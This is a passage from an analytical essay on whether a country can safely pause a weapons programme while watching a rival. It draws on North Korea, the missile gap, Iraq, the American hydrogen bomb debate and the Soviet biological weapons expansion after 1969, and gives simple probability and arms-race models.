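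The size of the hidden programme in 2002 is still unclear. American officials lowered their confidence in the estimate in 2007. Koch reports in *Weapons grade*, a 2010 magazine profile, that the political scientist Alexander Montgomery thought the estimate dubious. Montgomery pointed out that warnings about North Korea had grown more ominous just as American policy hardened. Other experts objected that imported centrifuges did not by themselves prove there was a developed programme. These doubts were reasonable, but in November of the same year North Korea showed the American physicist Siegfried Hecker a new hall at Yongbyon that its engineers said held 2,000 centrifuges. The programme was real, though the North Koreans said they had begun building that hall only in 2009, and American analysts may well have exaggerated what existed in 2002.

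North Korea never finished the two larger reactors, which together could have made enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year, so the freeze was not simply a fraud. The American response to the alarm also did harm. Ending the deal over a slower programme that nobody could see properly removed the inspectors from the plutonium, which was the quicker route to a bomb. Critics of the Agreed Framework reply, with some reason, that Washington could hardly go on sending oil to a government that was cheating, but there were steps between carrying on as before and letting the whole arrangement collapse. The Agreed Framework was also a signed agreement with inspectors on the spot, and a party to a unilateral pause would normally have neither.

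### The imagined rivals

The Manhattan Project began as a race against Germany. German chemists had split the uranium atom in Berlin in 1938, and many of the refugee scientists who pressed for an American bomb believed Hitler might get one first. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, describes how Germany decided in June 1942 against a full-scale effort. Its scientists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and other weapons needed the labour and raw materials. A small research programme continued, hampered by a mistake about graphite that went uncorrected because American work was secret.

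The Americans did not learn this for more than two years. In November 1944 the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists sent behind the Allied armies to investigate German research, seized papers in Strasbourg showing that the German project was far behind. According to Jackson, in *Book Review Roundtable*, the historian Vince Houghton attributes the success of American intelligence against Germany, and its failure against the Soviet Union, to the way Groves centralised the German effort under his own command. That may have helped, but it must also have helped that Allied troops could enter German laboratories and read the files, which nobody could do in Russia.

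Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, had joined the project only because he feared a German bomb. He left after hearing in late 1944 that the Germans had given up their bomb programme. His colleagues stayed, and the United States tested its first bomb two months after Germany surrendered. By then the project had other purposes. Rotblat later recalled hearing Groves say, in March 1944, that the real point of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets.

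*Are you really in a race?* suggests that this mistaken race brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade. That figure is a guess, and a rather high one, given that other countries also knew about fission by 1939. The fear was reasonable at first, because a German bomb would have been catastrophic and even a modest chance of one was worth acting on. The later response deserves more criticism, because the news that Germany was not close to a bomb made so little difference to anyone except Rotblat.

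The "missile gap" lasted from 1957 to 1961. After the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched Sputnik, the US Air Force and the CIA predicted that the Soviets would have several hundred such missiles by 1960 or 1961, and perhaps as early as 1959. Analysts then used satellite photographs to look for them. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on American nuclear planning at the time, wrote that the Soviets had four, all at one site, when the United States had about forty. The official estimate of September 1961 was more cautious, at 10 to 25 launchers. Nikita Khrushchev had encouraged the error by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. His bluff hid a lack of progress, and the United States spent money on missiles partly in response to it.

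In a similar, earlier mistake, American estimates in the mid-1950s credited the Soviet Union with hundreds of long-range bombers, and the United States built up its own fleet to more than 2,500. According to the essay, the Soviet Union had 30 M-4s, its main type, in 1956. Only 93 were ever built.

British analysts worked from much the same raw intelligence as the Americans and came closer to the true number of intercontinental missiles, though they did rather badly on shorter-range ones. Poor information therefore doesn't fully explain the American errors. *Watching the Bear*, a CIA study of the agency's analysis of the Soviet Union, explains why analysts leaned towards plausible worst cases. They thought an underestimate could bring defeat, while an overestimate would only mean more protection than needed. They also tended to treat Soviet plans as fixed, and rarely considered that Moscow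 might be reacting to what Washington built. If a rival does react, the extra protection can create the threat it was meant to guard against.

Forecasts were sometimes also too low, even for missiles. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued in a 1974 essay that American forecasts after the missile gap mostly underestimated what the Soviets later deployed.

### Iraq's missing proof

In the summer of 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed most of its undeclared chemical and biological weapons and kept poor records of what it had done. When it later admitted this, inspectors could confirm that it had destroyed some weapons but not how many. They were still asking about anthrax and nerve agent when they returned in late 2002. Iraqi officials offered interviews and dug up fragments at the old disposal sites, but they could not account for the full amounts. The United States and its allies invaded in March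 2003, and the team they sent to search the country found no stockpiles.

Saddam obstructed inspectors partly because he feared for his life. He also wanted to deter Iran by making it think he might still have the weapons, and Bollfrass thinks this deliberate ambiguity most likely influenced American assessments.

Analysts had missed the calutrons for nine years, so they had good reason to trust Iraqi denials less and to expect skilful concealment. This made matters worse, because the more skill they credited Iraq with, the less they could learn from finding nothing. In the opening example, finding nothing lowers A's suspicion only because a real programme has a 60 per cent chance of leaving evidence that A can find. If A comes to believe that a real programme would leave no more evidence than an imaginary one, its suspicion stays at 30 per cent however many inspections find nothing.

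Iraq's position is also a warning to a party that pauses sincerely. If it dismantles a programme in private, it may be unable to prove this years later, because the records and witnesses it could easily have arranged at the time can't be supplied afterwards.

### What the systematic studies count

Famous failures are a poor guide to how often intelligence goes wrong, so several political scientists have tried to count the errors, and they disagree. Montgomery examined American estimates of 16 countries suspected of seeking the bomb, from wartime Germany to Iraq in the 1990s, and Koch reports that Montgomery found overestimates in nine. *Misunderestimation* (2006), a conference paper also covering 16 states, concludes that the United States overestimated programmes much more often than it underestimated them or got them right, chiefly because existing policy distorted the analysis. Montgomery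 and Adam Mount published a study of the question in 2014.

In an article for Good Authority, a political science site, Bollfrass reports nearly the opposite. By his calculation, American and British estimates during the Cold War were right well over 90 per cent of the time. Among the errors made since the 1960s, underestimates were ten times as common as overestimates.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each study counts. Montgomery chose states thought to have wanted the bomb and judged how well American analysts had tracked each. Bollfrass scored individual estimates, and many in a large set will be easy to get right, such as a report that a government has not yet decided anything. Analysts can be right nine times in ten overall and still do badly on the few countries that matter most. The two studies also disagree about which way analysts err, which is harder to explain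 by what they counted.

*Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021) is the most useful of these studies for A's problem because both kinds of error can be calculated from it. It covers close to 200 American assessments, made between 1957 and 1966, of whether particular countries wanted or would seek nuclear weapons. Nearly 80 per cent of the testable ones were correct. The paper's online appendix gives separate success rates for predictions that a country would seek weapons and predictions that it would not. The figures below are derived from those rates.

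| | 1957–58 | 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|
| Country sought weapons, and analysts said so | 14 of 18 (78%) | 43 of 56 (77%) |
| Country did not, but analysts said it did or would | 18 of 25 (72%) | 8 of 100 (8%) |

In the 1950s American analysts predicted proliferation almost as readily for countries that had no interest in the bomb as for those that wanted it, so an alarm from them should have raised a 30 per cent suspicion to only 32 per cent. In the 1960s they caught about the same share of real cases with far fewer false alarms. An alarm would then have raised the same suspicion to 80 per cent, and a negative report would have lowered it to 10 per cent. The 1960s record is slightly better than the example at the start.

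According to the study, the estimates improved because analysts learned from early failures. Better cameras are an unlikely explanation, since the first spy satellites concentrated on countries such as China, India and Israel, while the estimates improved most for friendly states such as Sweden, Japan and West Germany. This also limits how far the result applies to a secretive rival, as most of the countries were open or allied. Analysts judged many of the countries several times, so the assessments are not independent. The assessments were also checked against what historians now know, so if a country successfully hid that it wanted the bomb, a report that it did not would count as correct.

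Bollfrass found that analysts usually described a country's current equipment accurately. Their errors were mainly about its intentions, and gathering more intelligence did not reliably reduce them. Analysts were also more inclined to exaggerate when they believed the country was in a nuclear race with a neighbour. This pattern rests mostly on evidence from India and does not hold for Argentina. If it holds in general, A would also be inclined to exaggerate, since it is watching B because it thinks the two are racing.

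Bollfrass reports in his Good Authority article that intelligence tended to be better where IAEA inspections were stricter. This was true even when inspectors were only checking the accounts of declared plants, because their presence made secret work harder to hide. Large programmes and those that relied heavily on imports were harder to judge.

The officials who receive such estimates add their own errors. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) analysed more than 60,000 judgements by national security officials and found that the officials were overconfident and tended towards false positives. Two minutes of training significantly improved their performance, which suggests that a government considering a pause should at least give its officials this training.

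### When an alarm should end a pause

Whether A should resume depends on the probability that B has a hidden programme and on what each mistake would cost. Let h be that probability, M the cost to A of staying paused while B secretly advances, and N the cost of resuming needlessly when B has stopped. Resuming is the better choice when

h > N/(N + M).

If the two mistakes are equally harmful, A should resume when h is above 50 per cent. In the opening example, h is 72 per cent after an alarm and 16 per cent without one, so A would resume only after an alarm. If a missed programme would do six times as much harm as a needless restart, the threshold falls to 14 per cent, and A should resume even without an alarm. If a needless restart would do three times as much harm as a missed programme, the threshold rises to 75 per cent, and A should stay paused even after an alarm.

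Monitoring of this quality can therefore change A's decision only when M is between about 0.4 and 5.25 times N. Outside that range, A would make the same choice whatever its spies reported. M includes the danger of a decisive breakout by B, and N includes the danger of the technology itself, since a needless restart exposes A to accidents that the pause would have prevented. Disagreements about whether to pause are often about the ratio of M to N, even when they seem to be about how likely the rival is to be cheating.

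A can check a first alarm before deciding how to respond. If a second, independent source also raises the alarm, the probability of a hidden programme rises from 72 to 94 per cent, and if that source finds nothing, the probability falls to 53 per cent. In 2007 the United States spent several months checking the Israeli photographs of the Syrian reactor against its own intelligence. It had time to do this because the reactor was not yet running. Israel bombed the reactor that September. While A checks, it can bring its own programme closer to readiness, ask B for an explanation, or offer to exchange visits.

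Better intelligence won't help a government that doesn't use what it has. A review of cases in a CIA journal found that when governments failed to act against the spread of nuclear weapons, a lack of timely intelligence was rarely the reason. A pausing party can guard against such inaction by deciding in advance what evidence would make it resume, and how much of its response window it is willing to use checking that evidence.

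## Whether a rival's programme depends on yours: the hydrogen bomb

A's pause can slow B if B is reacting to what it sees A do, or if B is learning from A, even if it learns only that something works. But B may have reasons of its own, such as another enemy, a leader's wish for prestige or a laboratory that wants the work. A's pause doesn't weaken those reasons, and may strengthen them by giving B a chance to take the lead.

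The hydrogen bomb is an unusually good case for telling these drivers apart. Between October 1949 and January 1950, American officials debated whether to renounce the weapon, knowing that the Soviet Union might be developing it in secret. Soviet documents released decades later show what the Soviet programme was doing at the time.

### The American debate

An atomic bomb splits heavy atoms, a process called fission. A hydrogen bomb, which American officials then called the "Super", uses a fission bomb to ignite fusion, the joining of light atoms such as deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Deuterium is cheap, and adding more makes a bigger explosion, with no natural upper limit. In 1949 nobody knew how to make a hydrogen bomb work. After the first Soviet atomic test that August, the physicist Edward Teller and his allies pressed for a crash programme. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian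 agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, asked its scientific advisers what to do.

All eight advisers at the meeting opposed an all-out effort, according to the General Advisory Committee's report (1949), though they gave a determined programme a better than even chance of producing the bomb within five years. Six of them, including the chairman, J. Robert Oppenheimer, wanted an unqualified commitment not to develop it. They feared it could become a "weapon of genocide" and hoped that American restraint would set an example. But their argument did not depend on the Soviets following that example, because they thought that American work on the bomb would not deter Soviet work, and that if the Soviets ever used one, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its many atomic bombs.

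As a hedge, the committee also proposed producing more fissile material and more atomic weapons for the battlefield, and continuing work on the booster, a fission bomb that uses a little fusion fuel to increase its power.

The other two, Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, wanted the president to declare the weapon wrong and invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it. They thought such a pledge would not need inspectors, because existing instruments would very probably detect an advanced programme when it tested a weapon. The main report supported them on a crucial point, that nobody could be sure a design worked without exploding one. The report describes their position as conditional on the Soviet response, though they did not specify in their own statement what the United States should do if the Soviet Union refused.

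In *Development of a “Super” Bomb*, Lilienthal (1949), the commission's chairman, told President Truman that the commissioners had split three to two against development. They agreed that the Soviets knew the basic ideas and could probably build the bomb about as fast as the United States, and that American instruments would detect the first Soviet test. Gordon Dean, in the minority, argued that renouncing the bomb would offer the Soviets a monopoly, alarm Western Europe and have no good effect on the Kremlin. He preferred to approach Moscow secretly about arms control and develop the bomb if that failed. Henry Smyth, in the majority, replied in effect that a decision not to build was easier to reverse than a decision to build.

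Both sides accepted that the Soviets might succeed, so they disagreed largely about how much harm being behind would do. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) thought a Soviet monopoly would be "intolerable", while Oppenheimer's group thought the United States could tolerate it.

On 31 January 1950 Truman announced in his *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950) that work would continue on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb, until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. The Soviets saw this announcement but not his instructions, which were more cautious than it sounded. In a letter to Lilienthal that day, now in the *Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (1950), he asked the Atomic Energy Commission to assess whether the bomb was feasible and to settle the scale and pace of the work with the Department of Defense.

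### What Moscow was doing

The Soviet Union had been studying the hydrogen bomb since 1945. German Goncharov, a physicist who worked on the Soviet bomb and later wrote its history from the archives, says in *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* that intelligence about American work prompted the first official inquiries. Around the same time, the physicist Yakov Frenkel, who had not seen any of that intelligence, suggested using an atomic bomb to fuse light atoms. A small theoretical group began work in June 1946.

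In March 1948 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the American bomb and was spying for Moscow, handed over a detailed account of the Super. Soviet leaders took it as evidence that the Americans might be close to a major advance, and in June they ordered a larger study, which brought in the young physicist Andrei Sakharov. But the Super had low priority in the United States and had produced no practical result. American restraint did nothing to reassure Moscow, because the United States had not announced it and the Soviets were judging the programme from stolen papers.

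By the middle of 1949 Soviet scientists had drawn up recommendations for a full programme, but the leadership held off. Goncharov reports in *The Race Accelerates* that a committee took up the question within four days of Truman's announcement, and that on 26 February the government ordered the development of a hydrogen bomb. This is the best evidence that the Soviets were reacting to the United States, but it rests only on timing. Soviet nuclear scientists were working on their first atomic bomb until August 1949, and some would have been free for the next project anyway.

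The reactions continued. A month after the first big American test, the security chief Lavrenti Beria ordered "every effort" on the Soviet bomb.

| Test | Date | Yield in megatons | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| American "Mike" | November 1952 | 10 | Two-stage, but an 80-ton apparatus that no aircraft could carry |
| Soviet "Layer Cake" | August 1953 | 0.4 | Single-stage, in a casing that an aircraft could carry |
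| American "Bravo" | March 1954 | 15 | Two-stage, easily adapted for aircraft |
| Soviet RDS-37 | November 1955 | 1.6 | Two-stage, dropped from an aircraft at about half its full power |

In a two-stage bomb, a method Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found in 1951, radiation from a fission explosion compresses a separate fusion charge, which can be made as large as the designer likes. The Layer Cake, Sakharov's idea, wrapped layers of uranium and fusion fuel around a core and compressed them all with ordinary explosives, which limited its power. People who count the Layer Cake as a hydrogen bomb put the Soviet lag at about ten months. *Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, counts from Mike to the first Soviet test of a similar design and puts the lag at three years.

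Soviet scientists also had their own reasons to continue. In July 1950 they considered a pure fission bomb of several hundred kilotons, and their calculations suggested it could compete with the Layer Cake. They decided that it could not replace the hydrogen bomb, partly because only the hydrogen bomb would demonstrate that they had mastered fusion and opened the way to almost unlimited power. The Soviet Union would also have kept its main security motive if the United States had renounced the hydrogen bomb, because the advisers who recommended renunciation also wanted a larger American stock of atomic bombs.

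### How much the Soviets learned

Espionage helped the Soviets much less with the hydrogen bomb than with the atomic bomb. Their first atomic bomb was a copy of an American one, and the Federation of American Scientists' newsletter (FAS, 1994) cites estimates that spies saved them about two years. *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017) concludes from Soviet documents that stolen information was of limited value to the hydrogen bomb programme and produced neither of its two designs.

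This was partly luck. Fuchs's 1948 papers described using radiation to compress fusion fuel, which later proved to be the essential idea. Soviet designers preferred a simpler arrangement and kept his as a backup that they never analysed. Secrecy also hindered them. When Igor Tamm, the head of Sakharov's group, needed intelligence data on how readily deuterium fuses with tritium, another form of hydrogen, officials refused to show him the documents. They sent him the numbers on 27 April 1949 without saying where they came from. An American journal had published similar data twelve days earlier.

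These figures showed that the fusion fuel the group had proposed for the Layer Cake would work far better than they had assumed. An American halt to bomb development would have kept the figures from the Soviets only if it had also stopped the publication of basic physics.

It is harder to say what the Soviets learned from the American tests. Goncharov believes that Bravo convinced them that an efficient design existed, and by elimination that it must have two stages. They worked out how to use radiation in March and April 1954, within weeks of the test. Goncharov thinks the trigger was the gap in power between Bravo and the Layer Cake, but *The Riddle of the Third Idea*, an article by a historian of science in Scientific American, says there is no evidence that anyone in the Soviet programme noticed the gap. It suggests that Sakharov may have reached the idea independently, but admits that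 the evidence is circumstantial.

### What waiting would have cost

In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, tries to work out what would have happened if Truman had followed his advisers. He supposes that the United States renounced the Super and the Soviets ignored its example. The Soviets would still have tested the Layer Cake in August 1953. American instruments would have detected the test, and the United States would have begun a crash programme with experimental results from the booster and better computers than it had in 1950.

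In York's "worst plausible" case, the Soviets test a two-stage bomb in November 1955, as they actually did. The United States tests its own between September 1955 and April 1956, between two months ahead and five months behind. York thinks such a gap would have been harmless, because building a large force takes years after a first test, and American production capacity was greater. The United States would also have had a 500-kiloton fission bomb, like the one it actually tested in 1952. In the case he considers most probable, the Soviets take until 1957 or 1958 without an American test to prompt them. He also allows a small chance that the delay would have lasted until Eisenhower and Khrushchev could agree to control the weapon.

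The Soviet documents weaken York's argument for a long delay. Goncharov dates the Soviet search for a two-stage design to 1952, before Mike, and Sakharov and a colleague sketched one in January 1954, before Bravo. Wellerstein and Geist add that the Layer Cake was less of a dead end than American experts thought, because a simplified version could serve as the second stage. The Soviets might therefore have found a two-stage design without any American test to encourage them. But York's worst case already assumes no delay, so his claim that the risk was tolerable still holds.

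His assumption that the United States would have restarted in August 1953 is more doubtful. Fermi was right about detection, and he sat on the panel that found signs of substantial fusion in the fallout from the Layer Cake. However, the panel also concluded that the bomb relied on boosting, and the American advisers had explicitly approved boosters. The Soviet government actually boasted that it had tested a hydrogen bomb. If it had signed Fermi and Rabi's pledge, it could have called the same device a boosted atomic bomb, and Washington might have spent months or years arguing about whether the test was a violation. If the United States had waited for the unmistakable test of November 1955 and then taken as long as it did after Truman's decision, it would not have caught up until the summer of 1958.

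York's calculation also leaves out much of what worried Dean, who feared the political effects of a Soviet lead. *NSC 68*, a National Security Council strategy paper of April 1950, similarly warned that if the Soviets got the weapon first, they would be much more likely to put pressure on the West or attack the United States. A large stock of atomic bombs might have prevented an attack without stopping frightened allies from making concessions.

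### Sakharov's verdict

Sakharov later defended Teller's determination to build the bomb. EncycloSearch's *Andrei Sakharov* quotes him as saying that Moscow would have seen any American decision to pause or give up the work as either a clever trick or stupidity. Either way, he says, the Soviets would have avoided the trap and taken advantage of the mistake.

That deserves some weight, especially from a man who became a dissident and had no wish to flatter American hawks. But in early 1950 Sakharov was a 28-year-old physicist who had no part in the leadership's decisions. His account also fits awkwardly with Goncharov's finding that the leadership waited for Truman before ordering a bomb. Leaders who were determined to exploit any American hesitation could have given the order in mid-1949, when the recommendations were ready. They may well have distrusted American promises and still seen less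 urgency when the Americans did not seem to be rushing. (The Soviet reaction to a real American renunciation, of biological weapons in 1969, supports Sakharov's more pessimistic view.)

### The wider record

In 1979 Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, told Congress that the Soviets built weapons when the United States built them, and kept building when it cut back. If that was generally true, the Soviets had mainly their own reasons for building. Brown was arguing for a defence budget, but many people without that interest agreed with him.

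Political scientists have tried to test such claims with an equation devised by the English physicist Lewis Fry Richardson. If x is B's level of arms and y is A's, then

dx/dt = ky − ax + g,

where k is how strongly B reacts to A, a is the drag of cost, and g stands for B's own motives. If A's level stays constant, B's settles at (ky + g)/a. Suppose a = 1 and y = 4. A reactive B with k = 0.5 and g = 2 settles at 4, and so does a self-driven B with k = 0.1 and g = 3.6. If A then disarms completely, the first falls to 2 and the second only to 3.6. A cannot tell which rival it faces by looking at B's current level of arms.

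Studies that fit equations of this kind to American and Soviet military spending have had mixed results. Each country's spending usually follows its own previous level closely, and the rival's spending often adds little to the prediction. The main weakness is that the true Soviet budget was secret, so researchers had to use Western estimates, which could be badly wrong. In 1983 the CIA concluded that Soviet weapons purchases had hardly grown since 1976, which means they had been roughly flat when Brown spoke. Total spending is also too crude a measure to show a reaction involving a single weapon, like the Soviet decision of February 1950. Richardson's equation also has no term for learning, so it cannot show whether a pause would slow B by giving it less to copy.

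The hydrogen bomb record is more informative than the budget studies because it dates individual decisions. It suggests that when the Soviets sped up depended mainly on their reaction to the United States. This is fairly well supported, though the leaders' motives have to be inferred mostly from the order of events. Learning from the United States probably mattered less, and what the Soviets gained from American tests is still disputed. The Soviets had strong enough reasons of their own that they would very likely have continued the programme after an American renunciation, so Truman could reasonably have hoped for at most a delay, perhaps of a year or two.

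## A pause the rival did not believe: biological and chemical weapons

The United States did not follow the scientists who opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949, but twenty years later it tried something close to their idea with biological weapons. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the country would give up these weapons, dispose of its stocks and confine its research to defence. He hoped other countries would follow but did not make that a condition. The Soviet Union went on to build by far the largest biological weapons programme in the world.

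### How the United States gave them up

Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* says that the American programme had just reached fruition after 25 years of effort. Trials on land and at sea had persuaded the Army that, at least by its own calculations, it could carry out a large-scale attack.

The American programmes were in political trouble. American forces were using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, which many governments considered a breach of the 1925 Geneva Protocol, the treaty against using chemical and biological weapons in war. At home, open-air tests of nerve gas and the dumping of old chemical weapons at sea had caused rows. According to Wright, in *Preventing a Biological Arms Race*, a Senate committee voted in the summer of 1969 to cut the whole $16 million authorisation for offensive chemical and biological research. By then the defence secretary, Melvin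 Laird, had told Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, that he was worried about the programmes, and on 28 May Kissinger had ordered a review by all the agencies concerned.

In Bidgood and Revill's account of the review, the President's Science Advisory Committee reported that biological weapons were slow to act, unreliable in the field, unpredictable in their effects and hard to store. It recommended that the United States stop making and stockpiling them but continue its defensive work. Other agencies disagreed, but in November the National Security Council, the president's main forum for such decisions, came to much the same view. It judged that the weapons had little value for retaliation, which nuclear weapons could already provide more reliably. Many officers also disliked them. The council chose to keep chemical weapons, partly because it thought they were a deterrent.

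Another argument for restraint was selfish and did not depend on the Soviet Union. Wright quotes Han Swyter, a former Defense Department official, who told a scientific symposium that October that the spread of chemical and biological weapons would reduce American power, because cheap weapons of mass destruction would erode the country's enormous advantage in expensive weapons. If American restraint discouraged a dozen poorer countries from seeking such weapons, the United States could gain even if Moscow ignored its example.

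The administration does not seem to have told Moscow about the announcement beforehand, but it tried afterwards to prove that it was sincere. In February 1970 it extended the renunciation to toxins, poisons that living things produce, after members of Congress noticed that Nixon had left them out. It began destroying stocks and converting facilities in July 1971, with reporters watching, and published more about its remaining research. It also invited the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, to see former weapons buildings that were becoming cancer laboratories.

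Petrovsky came with three colleagues in August 1972 and complained that the visit was superficial. His complaint had some merit, because the conversion had hardly begun and the building looked much as the Army had left it.

A less visible problem was the wording of Nixon's secret directive, which still allowed research into offensive uses of biological agents where defence required it. Wright points out that whether research was allowed therefore depended on its motive, not its product. Outsiders can't verify that motive by inspecting a laboratory.

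### The Soviet expansion

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since about 1928. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes the programme as stagnating by the late 1960s. Stalin and Khrushchev had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, whose theories drove genuine genetics out of most Soviet laboratories, and military biology suffered too. Igor Domaradskij, who later worked in the programme, claimed that the military command had considered ending it.

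If that is right, Nixon's announcement came at a promising moment. But sometime between 1969 and 1971 the Soviet leadership decided to rebuild the programme around genetic engineering. CISSM's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, a summary from a University of Maryland research centre, dates the Central Committee's approval of a massive expansion to the end of 1971.

A new department of the General Staff, the 15th Directorate, ran the programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, which appeared to be a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise but reported to the directorate. The cover was easy to maintain because the country already had a large industry that used microbes to make medicines and food supplements. In a satellite picture, a new Biopreparat plant would have looked like a factory for hospital medicines.

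The programme was even more secret than the nuclear one, because the Soviet Union was about to promise that no such programme existed. Its scale became clear only later. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts five military sites and nearly 50 institutes and production plants under civilian cover. Alibek (1998), Biopreparat's former first deputy director, told Congress in *Terrorist and Intelligence Operations* that Biopreparat had more than half of the programme's staff. Common estimates are about 30,000 people for Biopreparat alone and 60,000 or more for the whole programme. These figures are uncertain because they come largely from former insiders and include some people who did ordinary civilian work.

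### A convention without inspectors

While planning this expansion, the Soviet Union was also negotiating a ban. Britain had proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone, but Moscow had insisted on dealing with chemical weapons at the same time. It dropped this demand in 1971, and on 5 August the two superpowers presented identical drafts of the Biological Weapons Convention. The treaty opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975.

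The convention bans developing, making and keeping biological weapons, but it has no inspectors or other system for checking compliance. CISSM says the two superpowers removed provisions for on-site verification and a ban on research from the British draft, though accounts differ on whether that draft provided for inspections. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Detection and punishment were so unlikely that the convention could hardly meet the deterrence condition set out earlier.

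Inspection would have been difficult in any case. The convention allows work on dangerous microbes for protective and peaceful purposes, so an inspector who found such work would still have to judge its purpose. In the 1990s governments negotiated over a system of declarations and visits. The United States rejected the result in 2001, partly because it thought visits would expose its defensive research and its companies' secrets without catching a careful cheat. This is the transparency–security trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe, in a field where civilian and military uses look unusually alike.

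Neither superpower seems to have regarded the subject as very important. Nixon was dismissive of the convention in private, and both governments cared more about the nuclear missile talks, which might benefit from a quick success here. This probably explains why they could agree so fast on a ban that neither could verify.

### How the secret came out

In April 1979, people in Sverdlovsk, in the Urals, began to die of anthrax. An accident at a military production plant had released spores, and the wind carried them over part of the city and six villages beyond it. At least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed meat from infected animals. Anthrax occurs naturally in livestock, so the story was plausible, and some eminent American scientists thought it was probably true.

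The American government did not, and it asked Moscow for an explanation in 1980. But it could not prove its case without going to the city. In 1992 a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had earlier found the meat story credible, visited and found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the military compound. This pattern had existed since 1979, but foreigners had been unable to get the victims' addresses.

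The programme continued after the accident. The authorities closed the plant and moved its production to Kazakhstan. For another ten years, Western governments suspected a violation but did not know how large it was.

In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and became the first insider to describe the programme, about 18 years after the decision to expand it. Iraq's calutrons stayed secret for about half that time.

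President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had violated the convention. That September Russia signed a statement with Britain and the United States promising access to its biological sites. Russia never opened the military institutes, and by Zilinskas's account the defence ministry undermined Yeltsin's attempt to close the programme. After Vladimir Putin came to power, Russia again said that the Soviet work had been purely defensive. It now says it has no stockpile and does no illegal work, according to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*. Yeltsin's admission therefore did not settle whether the programme had ended.

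### Why Moscow expanded

The documents needed to answer this are still classified in Moscow. The best substitute is the interviews with former weapons scientists that Zilinskas and Milton Leitenberg conducted for their 2012 history. Most of the scientists came from the civilian side of the programme, where even managers were not cleared to know how the top decisions were made. Their accounts are therefore good evidence of what the leadership told its scientists, but much weaker evidence of what it thought.

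The scientists had all attended KGB briefings where officers told them that the United States was still developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to keep up. Some found this crude. Sergei Rogov, who headed Moscow's institute for American studies, said in an interview that the Soviet military would not have believed the American assurances whatever the United States did to prove them.

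Disbelief was therefore widespread, but it may not have reached the top. Zilinskas thinks that the heads of Soviet intelligence saw the raw reports and knew the Americans had stopped. The story that circulated below them was that the Americans had closed their military laboratories but moved the work to universities and private companies. Touring the empty laboratories could not disprove this, because people who believed the story already expected inspectors to find nothing, as with Iraq thirty years later.

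The proof also came late. The United States began destroying its stocks 20 months after Nixon's speech, and Petrovsky's visit came 13 months later. If the Central Committee approved the expansion at the end of 1971, it had seen only the first few months of the destruction, though faster action might not have changed its mind.

The United States caused some of the Soviet disbelief itself. Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, describes how Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence general secretly working for the United States, passed Moscow false reports that the Americans had kept a clandestine biological programme. The Soviet leadership stepped up its own work in January 1973, at about the time it received the reports. The timing suggests a connection, but the leadership had already approved the expansion by then, so the reports probably did not prompt it, though they may have made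 it larger. American intelligence was still undermining the White House, which was trying to convince the Soviet Union that the United States had stopped.

There is better evidence that fear of falling behind in genetics was a reason for the original decision. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a gifted young biochemist who advised the Politburo, championed the programme. Western biologists were moving quickly towards genetic engineering, and after Lysenko few Soviet biologists could follow them. Pasechnik said that Ovchinnikov sent the Central Committee a memorandum in 1970 or early 1971 urging it to apply the new biology to weapons. Pasechnik had not read the memorandum but knew of it from friends in the Academy of Sciences. But nearly all the former weapons scientists who gave interviews named Ovchinnikov as the most influential person behind the programme.

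The fear was real, but the weapons may have been mainly a way to pay for catching up. Ovchinnikov is supposed to have said that nobody would give scientists money for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". The remark may be apocryphal. Several of his former colleagues did say, though, that biological weapons did not interest him for their own sake. In 1974 a second decree extended support for the new biology to medicine, farming and industry, which is what one would expect if the weapons were partly a means to an end. (That was also the year in which Western biologists paused some of their own genetic engineering experiments because they feared an accident.)

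Ovchinnikov found a military ally in General Yefim Smirnov, who had run the biological programme since the 1950s. Some of Smirnov's colleagues thought that nuclear weapons had made his programme pointless. Zilinskas suggests that the American renunciation may have helped their case, since Washington had just concluded that biological weapons had little military use. If so, the pause influenced the Soviet debate in the way its supporters would have wanted, but Smirnov's critics still lost that debate.

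Smirnov's best answer was to claim that the Americans were secretly going ahead, and material to support this was easy to find. In 1970, for instance, a journal of the US Army's staff college published a speculative article about future biological weapons. In the Soviet Union, such an article would normally have meant official approval, and Soviet officers probably read it that way. Soviet military intelligence also habitually exaggerated American capabilities, which helped the generals get money.

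Former Soviet planners have said that Brezhnev took little interest in military questions and that the General Staff both defined the threats and chose the weapons to meet them. Their account fits the institutional explanation well, but they were talking mostly about nuclear missiles, and biology never comes up in the two volumes that record their testimony. Zilinskas therefore has to assume that decisions about biological weapons were made in the same way, which is sensible but unproven.

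When Leitenberg and Zilinskas asked former weapons scientists where the Soviet Union would have used the weapons, many said China. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on the border in 1969, and the General Staff worried about the size of China's population. No limit the United States put on its own laboratories could have removed that motive.

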